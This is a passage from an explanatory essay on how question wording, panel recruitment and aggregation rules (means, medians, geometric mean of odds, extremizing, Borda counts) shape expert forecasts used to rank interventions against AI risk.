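| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 17%, 22% | 0.10%, 0.12% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

Both groups associated regulation with a larger proportional fall in risk than the international body, and neither associated testing with any fall. They disagreed most about the alignment solution, which the concerned group associated with the largest fall and the median sceptic with none. The dispute therefore matters to a funder considering alignment research, but perhaps not to one choosing between regulation and an international body.

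These figures can't be used to rank the interventions. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took account of everything an event would reveal about the world, so the forecasts are open to the confounding described earlier, which could hide a benefit from testing. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each forecast for most of these questions. These limitations may also explain why testing did so badly here, when the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues rated risk assessments and audits before release so highly.

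The expected timing of the danger could also change how each group ranks interventions. The sceptics place most of the danger after 2100, so by their estimates a safeguard that becomes obsolete in 2060 would miss most of it. That gives them more reason to favour lasting institutions, while the concerned group has more reason to fund whatever works before 2045.

People can also agree on a forecast and still want different policies. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median economist and the median member of the public both expected economic growth of about 2.5% a year. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee, whereas the public favoured all three. The two groups may have disagreed about what those policies would do, or wanted different things from them. An organiser who asks panellists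 only which policies they support can't tell which explanation is right.

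## How question wording and panel selection change the answers

Organisers can also create disagreement by how they word a question and whom they invite. Researchers have measured some of these effects and only suspect others. A few of the measured effects are larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

### Every task or every job

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking when machines could outperform people at everything. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table shows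 when respondents expected a 50% chance of each, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. A year of news that included the launch of ChatGPT brought the date for tasks forward by 13 years, which is much less than the gap between the two dates.

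Grace and colleagues don't know why people asked about jobs gave later dates than people asked about tasks. The researchers told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The jobs group first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find full automation harder to imagine. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question excluded deployment. If specialists reviewing the survey misread the question, some respondents probably did too.

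The answer format also mattered. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

The wording could therefore change how a funder ranks slow projects. An international inspectorate that was started in 2023 and took 40 years to set up would be ready 16 years too late for machines that arrive in 2047, but 53 years early for machines that arrive in 2116. Averaging the dates would hide the problem. Like Grace and colleagues, organisers can give different wordings to random groups and publish both results. They can then check whether the ranking of interventions changes.

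The median expert in LEAP's spring 2026 survey gave 2050 as the date for AGI. That is later than the date given in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence, even though LEAP's definition should be easier to meet. This doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because different people answered a different question.

### Percentages and odds

The largest measured effect comes from a survey of several hundred members of the public. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described it in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). At first, respondents' median estimates were a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities,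 such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for AI fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, and the median for all causes fell to one in 15 million.

Neither set of answers clearly reflects what respondents believed. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

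AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt that the AI researchers' median of 5% is an error of this kind. The better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably had time to compare it with other unlikely events, give about the same numbers as those who haven't, or slightly higher ones. A weaker argument is that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. The public's median for all causes was also 5% before it collapsed.

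A safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI would save, on average, 16 million of today's 8 billion people if the risk is 2%, but only about 27 if it is one in 30 million. The response format could therefore determine whether a funder works on preventing extinction at all. Both the response format and the gap between experts and superforecasters matter less for choosing between two safeguards against extinction.

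Organisers can test response formats on rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. This was one person's guess, but Karger said early results from an experiment with a few hundred people also favoured some formats over others. In 2024 his team had not yet tried the reference list on superforecasters or domain experts, so nobody knew whether those groups' estimates of AI risk would fall as far.

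### Splitting and lumping risks

People can also give a higher probability to part of a risk than to the whole. Grace and colleagues asked random groups of researchers about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% when the cause was future AI advances in general, and 10% when it was people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Naming a specific cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. Rounding may also exaggerate a small difference, because many people round to 5% or 10%.

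Asking about extinction without naming a cause also has drawbacks. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. The general question is enough for that, but a funder can't use it to compare a safeguard against bioweapons with research on controlling AI. To allow that comparison, organisers could ask panellists for the total risk and the risk from each cause, including "anything else", and have them adjust their answers until the parts add up to the total.

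How risks are grouped also affects how they rank. Saeri and colleagues asked every panellist to choose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks. The single category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, while 22.1% chose disinformation and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. If the last two had been one category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of panellists would have chosen it, depending on how many picked both, so it could easily have come first. Splitting weapons from cyberattacks might also have moved both down the list. With a different category on top, a funder who gave most to the top concern might switch from weapons controls to tools for verifying the source of a video, even though no panellist had changed their mind. Organisers can recalculate the ranking with different groupings, ideally putting together risks that the same intervention would reduce.

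### A share of votes reported as a probability

The 2025 LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of panellists would choose each one in 2030. The panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the average answers as experts' own probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the average expert had expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. After readers pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the announcement and the full report by Murphy and colleagues.

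The distinction is familiar from elections, where a candidate with 55% of the vote may have had a 90% chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) found that voters judge the closeness of a race differently when they see a probability of winning instead of a share of the vote. The election forecasters at PollyVote had to fit an equation to past surveys to convert people's expectations about who will win into a predicted vote share. If 70% of people who name one of the two main parties expect the incumbent party to win, the equation predicts that the incumbent party will get 52.5% of the two-party vote. LEAP has no past votes it could use to fit such an equation.

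An expert's best forecast of the vote combines three beliefs:

expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it isn't

Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 5% chance, and expects 80% of panellists to say it happened if it does and 20% to say so if it doesn't. Another gives it a 20% chance and expects those shares to be 95% and 5%. If asked what share of panellists will say rapid progress happened, both should answer 23%. Now suppose an emergency plan would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but only if progress is rapid, while training for regulators would cut it by 0.1 points in any case. The first expert should prefer the training, because she expects the plan to cut the risk by only 0.05 points, while the second expects a cut of 0.20 points and should prefer the plan.

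Asking about votes lets the institute score the forecasts, and the institute also argued that a panel's collective verdict is more trustworthy than one person's. But some panellists may not have answered the question as written, and at least one later said he had misread it. Organisers could first ask for each expert's own probability, then for the share of votes they expect under each scenario. The expert's own probability would be useful to a funder, and the organisers could still score the vote forecasts.

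### One label for very different harms

When Saeri and colleagues' panellists gave a risk a 20% chance of "catastrophe", they could have meant 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or permanent authoritarian rule. If the first two are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000. American regulators usually value a life at more than $10 million, which would make the deaths about 100 times as bad as the financial loss.

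The threshold for losses was originally $10 billion. The organisers raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. After the change, a loss of $50 billion fit no category, because "severe" losses still ended at $10 billion. The change probably also lowered the estimates for fraud and cyberattacks relative to risks that mainly threaten lives or democracy, though the organisers didn't measure this. They suspect that experts can picture the top level more easily for an attack than for gradual social change.

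On this scale, a grant that prevents a $100 billion fraud scores the same as one that prevents a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. Asking about deaths, money and political outcomes separately would be simpler. The funder could then decide how to weigh them, since that is a question of values on which AI experts have no special authority.

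### Who accepts, and who stays

Recruiting different people can shift an answer by more than a decade, even when the wording stays the same. The social media users and newsletter readers in the survey that Epoch AI analysed gave a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence, compared with 2047 among the published researchers. Three-quarters of the first group gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, while 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The first group answered later, after more progress in AI, so recruitment may not explain the whole difference.

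Low response rates can cause a similar bias within a survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Suppose 55% of respondents say this, but only 15% of the people invited reply. Then the share of everyone invited who hold this view could be anywhere from about 8% to 93%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. With 2,800 respondents, the usual margin of error would be only two points, because it ignores nonresponse. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recommend a wider margin that includes it.

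Organisers can narrow that range by finding out who didn't reply. About 15% of the 20,000 researchers contacted for the 2023 survey took part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents received $50. Women were 66% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and tended to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner and to see more risk. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so campaigners probably don't account for that figure.

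Saeri and colleagues have less evidence about their own panel. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20% completed the survey, and others joined through a public form or professional networks. They suspect that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk worry about it more than other experts do. Karger suspects the opposite bias in the 2022 tournament, because the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. If the absence of both groups biased the results, the true gap between experts and superforecasters would be wider than the one measured in the tournament.

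Dropout is easier to check, because the organisers have the early answers of people who leave. In the 2023 survey, about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if the missing 5% were the least worried people, and another 5% like them skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%. The tournament lost about half of its experts, so dropout could have mattered much more there. The Delphi study lost 58 panellists. Comparing their first answers with those of the panellists who stayed would show whether the people who left were more or less worried.

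### Experts who rate their own field

A panellist who works on audits may gain funding or status if audits rank first. The panellist may also have chosen the field because audits seemed the best option, so a high rating could be sincere and still biased. None of the surveys of AI interventions described earlier separates these effects from real knowledge. The closest evidence is from the 2022 tournament, in which climate technology specialists were too optimistic about their own subject.

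The Delphi study provides weak evidence in the other direction. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's top concerns but 20th for severity, which only specialists rated. This comparison covers just one risk, and concern and severity are different questions.

The bias could distort results most when panellists choose which interventions to rate, as they did in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of technical research. If specialists add half a point to their own field on a five-point scale, a field that only its own members rate will score higher than an equally good one that outsiders also rate. Organisers could randomly assign each intervention to some specialists and some outsiders. If specialists in nearly every field still rated their own work higher than outsiders did, bias would be a better explanation than knowledge, because knowledge should sometimes make people more pessimistic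 about what their field can do.

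## How to combine judgments into one ranking

Panellists will disagree even with careful wording and recruitment, and the rule for combining their answers can determine which intervention ranks first. In this example, five panellists estimate how many percentage points of risk each of three equally expensive interventions would remove.

| Panellist | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
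| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.08 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each intervention comes first under at least one common rule. The means rank them A, C, B, and the medians rank them C, B, A. Pairwise majorities give the same order as the medians, because three of the five panellists put C above B, and four put both B and C above A. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of an intervention's five estimates, is 0.25 for A, 1 for B and 0.97 for C, so it ranks them B, C, A.

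The result for A depends on the fifth panellist. The mean treats the estimate of 10 as if there were one chance in five that this panellist is right and the others are wrong. The median would be the same if the fifth panellist had said 0.2 or 50, so it is a sensible choice if extreme answers are usually mistakes. A majority vote counts the estimate as one vote for A, however large it is. The geometric mean gives the estimate less influence than the mean does. If a funder thinks exactly one panellist is right, A is the best choice as long as the chance that it's the fifth is above about 10%.

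Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the fifth panellist deserves that much trust. Two commenters on the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* give examples in which ten people make the same set of estimates, but the outlier is wrong in the first and right in the second. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the tickets look like a bargain. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

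An organiser should therefore read the fifth panellist's reasons before publishing a ranking. Choosing the rule before seeing any answers also prevents anyone from picking one that favours their preferred intervention.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Organisers face the same choice when they combine estimates of a risk. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is 10.1%. The geometric mean of odds is much lower:

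odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The two groups' odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, so the pooled odds are 0.0173 and the pooled probability is 1.7%. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the probability by 1 percentage point under the first method and by 0.17 under the second.

The median is an unreliable compromise when a panel is split into two camps. If 11 people said 20% and 11 said 0.12%, the median would be 10.1%. Adding one sceptic would lower it to 0.12%, and adding one concerned panellist instead would raise it to 20%.

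*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If one expert is roughly right and you have no idea which, the average of the experts' probabilities is the correct probability. Expected losses are also proportional to probabilities, not to their logarithms. Another advantage is that arithmetic means total 100% when exactly one of several events must happen. Suppose there are three such events, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean for each event is a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, and the medians total 75%. Murphy and colleagues use medians for most of LEAP's results, but averages for scenarios whose probabilities must total 100%.

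Supporters of the geometric mean reply that people with strong evidence tend to give extreme probabilities, and that the arithmetic mean hardly responds to very low ones. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. Another commenter on the essay simulated experts who had followed the same news up to different dates. The geometric method was more accurate because experts with later news usually gave more extreme forecasts.

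Pooling judgments by the geometric mean of odds can give one person enormous influence. In the adversarial collaboration, Claire put the risk at one in a billion and Riley put it at 30%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 15%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 0.002%. A single answer of zero would bring the pooled estimate to zero, whatever everyone else said.

For AI risk, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. The two groups had very different views of how the world works, so it is more natural to ask which view is right than to treat 20% and 0.12% as noisy estimates of the same number. The pooled risk is then roughly 20% multiplied by the weight a funder gives the concerned group. The groups were the same size only because the organisers recruited 11 people for each, so their size is no reason to weight them equally.

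### Extremizing

Sometimes the best combined forecast is more extreme than any individual's. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads and correctly put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. Two-thirds is also the right combined forecast if they saw the same flip. But if they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right forecast is three-quarters.

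Extremizing tries to make this correction by pushing a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula:

extremized *p* = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

With *a* = 1, nothing changes, while with *a* = 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%. Their first reason for moving forecasts away from 50% is that random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Someone whose best estimate is 99% can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by far more. This mostly affects the mean, but their second reason also applies to the median. Forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly stay closer to 50%, but the group has more information than any one member.

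The formula assumes that everyone started from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining forecasts, explains that extremizing should strictly move a forecast away from the forecasters' prior, the probability they held before seeing their evidence. This matters a lot for rare events. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence lowers each of them to 25%, the right combined forecast is 10%. If they start at 10% and independent evidence raises each of them to 25%, the right combined forecast is 50%.

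The same calculation gives very different results for the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, depending on where they started. If their evidence had been entirely separate, the combined risk would be 0.03% from a 50% starting point, which is below both groups' estimates, and 23% from a 0.1% starting point, which is above both. Organisers shouldn't extremize in a case like this, because the groups mainly disagree about where to start and their evidence overlapped heavily after two months of reading each other's arguments.

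### Accuracy on resolved questions

Baron and colleagues tested extremizing on 80 questions from the first year of the ACE tournament, in which 1,973 people made forecasts. For each question, they divided the forecasters into experts and non-experts by self-rated knowledge. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecasts combined | Plain score | Score after extremizing | Best value of *a* |
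|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 0.187 | 0.148 | 2.43 |
| Experts, median | 0.176 | 0.160 | 1.78 |
| Non-experts, mean | 0.196 | 0.139 | 3.08 |
| Non-experts, median | 0.184 | 0.153 | 2.34 |

The median beat the mean before extremizing, but not after. The gains from extremizing are probably overstated because Baron and colleagues chose each value of *a* to fit the same questions they used to measure those gains. They also found later cases in which the best *a* was below 1, presumably because those forecasts were already too extreme.

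Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used data from all four years of the tournament to study why averaging helps. For untrained people working alone, taking the mean improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by cancelling random errors. It also worsened the score by about 0.02 by pulling forecasts towards 50% and discarding some information. Averaging on a scale without end points, much as the geometric mean of odds does, almost eliminated the pull towards 50%. A more complex method that also extremizes did best overall, but simpler averaging beat it when nearly all the forecasters belonged to the same team. Members of a Delphi panel share their reasons, as teammates do, so extremizing would probably help less with their forecasts.

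This evidence favours the geometric mean of odds, or something close to it, for ordinary forecasting questions. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* says the record on Metaculus supports this too. The 2022 tournament is less informative. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but a group's mean forecast can never have a worse Brier score than its members' average, so we should expect some gain from combining forecasts.

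The tournament questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed were open for no more than 180 days, and people's disagreements about them were largely random error. Panellists who disagree about whether advanced AI would seek power may do so for reasons that averaging can't cancel. The evidence therefore supports using the geometric mean to forecast next quarter's AI incidents much more than to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100. Adding the performance weights described earlier doesn't change this, since they also come from short-range questions.

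### Calculating each person's effect first

Organisers can also get a ranking wrong by combining the answers too early. Suppose three panellists each estimate a risk with and without an audit law.

| Panellist | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| 3 | 20% | 19.5% | 0.5 |
| Median | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |

Subtracting one median risk from the other gives an effect of 4 points, but the median panellist expects an effect of only 0.5 points. The results differ because the two median risks come from different people. Means don't have this problem, since subtracting the mean risks and averaging each panellist's expected effect both give 1.5 points.

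In the nuclear study, Williams and colleagues avoided the error by calculating each person's change in risk before taking the median. The 0.85-point effect calculated earlier from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk is a difference between medians, so it might not be the effect a typical expert expected.

Multiplying medians causes a similar problem. Suppose three panellists think a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty by 0, 10 and 20 percentage points, and that the treaty would remove 2, 1 and 0 points of risk respectively. The product of the medians is 0.1 points, but two of the three panellists think the campaign would not reduce risk at all. The nuclear study asked the same people for both figures, so its organisers could calculate each grant's value separately for every panellist.

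An AI panel should collect the same information. Every panellist would estimate the risk of the same outcome by the same date, with and without each intervention. They would also estimate each intervention's chance of adoption with and without the grant. An anonymous code should link each person's answers. The form should also accept answers such as "1 in 20,000", because rounding to whole percentages would erase most of the effects.

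### Combining rankings without numbers

Some panellists may be able to say that audits would do more good than a treaty, but not how much more. Asking only for a ranking also removes differences between generous and strict raters. The simplest way to combine rankings is a Borda count, which gives points for each place. With three interventions, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. In the opening example, C gets 7 points, B gets 6 and A gets 2. Ranking by average position, as the nuclear study did, always gives the same order as a Borda count.

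Adding an option that nobody ranks first can change the order of the others in a Borda ranking. Suppose the organiser adds D, a weaker version of B that all five panellists expect to remove 0.9 points. With four options, first place earns three points, and the totals become 11 for B, 10 for C, 6 for D and 3 for A. B now ranks above C, although no panellist has changed their mind about either. An advocate for B could exploit this by proposing several slightly worse versions of it.

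Adding D doesn't affect the majority vote between B and C, but majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three panellists rank three interventions as follows:

- audits, treaty, research
- treaty, research, audits
- research, audits, treaty

Audits beat the treaty, the treaty beats research, and research beats audits, each by two votes to one. Whichever one a funder chose, most of the panel would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options without regard to the others, unless it copies one person's ranking.

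Rankings also omit the sizes of the effects. The fifth panellist would have ranked A first whether it removed 1.6 points or 10. Without the sizes, a funder can't divide effect by cost, or tell whether the last-ranked option is slightly useful or harmful. Organisers should therefore ask for numbers as well, even rough ones, and use the rankings as a check.

### When to report disagreement

A single ranking is reasonable if different rules and different groups produce nearly the same order, as experts and superforecasters did for the six nuclear policies. The opening example fails that test. An organiser could show how fragile its ranking is by repeatedly drawing five panellists at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and ranking the means each time. A would come first in 67% of the draws, last in 33%, and never second. Reporting that A comes first or last depending on one panellist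 is much more useful than reporting only that it comes first. These percentages measure only how much the ranking depends on who is on the panel, so a ranking could look perfectly stable and still be wrong if all five panellists share a mistake.

The organiser should also explain what the experts disagree about. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* traced its participants' widely varying estimates to disagreements about the most likely paths to escalation, how much the initial crisis matters, and, to a lesser extent, whether leaders could control a war after the first nuclear strike. Researchers can investigate these specific disagreements, which an average would not show.

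If the disagreement comes from different worldviews, each worldview should have its own ranking. The next table includes the two grants compared earlier, one that would halve the danger from AI that kills on purpose and one that would halve the danger from human misuse. It also includes a broad safeguard with made-up figures.

| Grant | Points removed: concerned group | Points removed: sceptics |
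|---|---|---|
| Research on deliberate harm by AI | 6 | 0.010 |
| Broad safeguard | 4 | 0.012 |
| Protection against misuse | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The broad safeguard comes second in both rankings and achieves at least two-thirds as much as the best option under either worldview. It is an attractive choice for a funder who needs both groups' support or has no idea how much weight to give each.

But this kind of robustness can mean giving up a large expected benefit. If the funder thinks there is even a 1% chance that the concerned group is right, choosing the broad safeguard over the research gives up an expected 0.02 points on that group's figures. That is more than the sceptics expect any of the three grants to achieve. Averaging the effects would favour the research unless the funder were at least 99.9% sure of the sceptics' view, so that view has almost no influence on a ranking by average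 effect. Publishing the two rankings with the effect sizes lets funders see this and apply their own weights.
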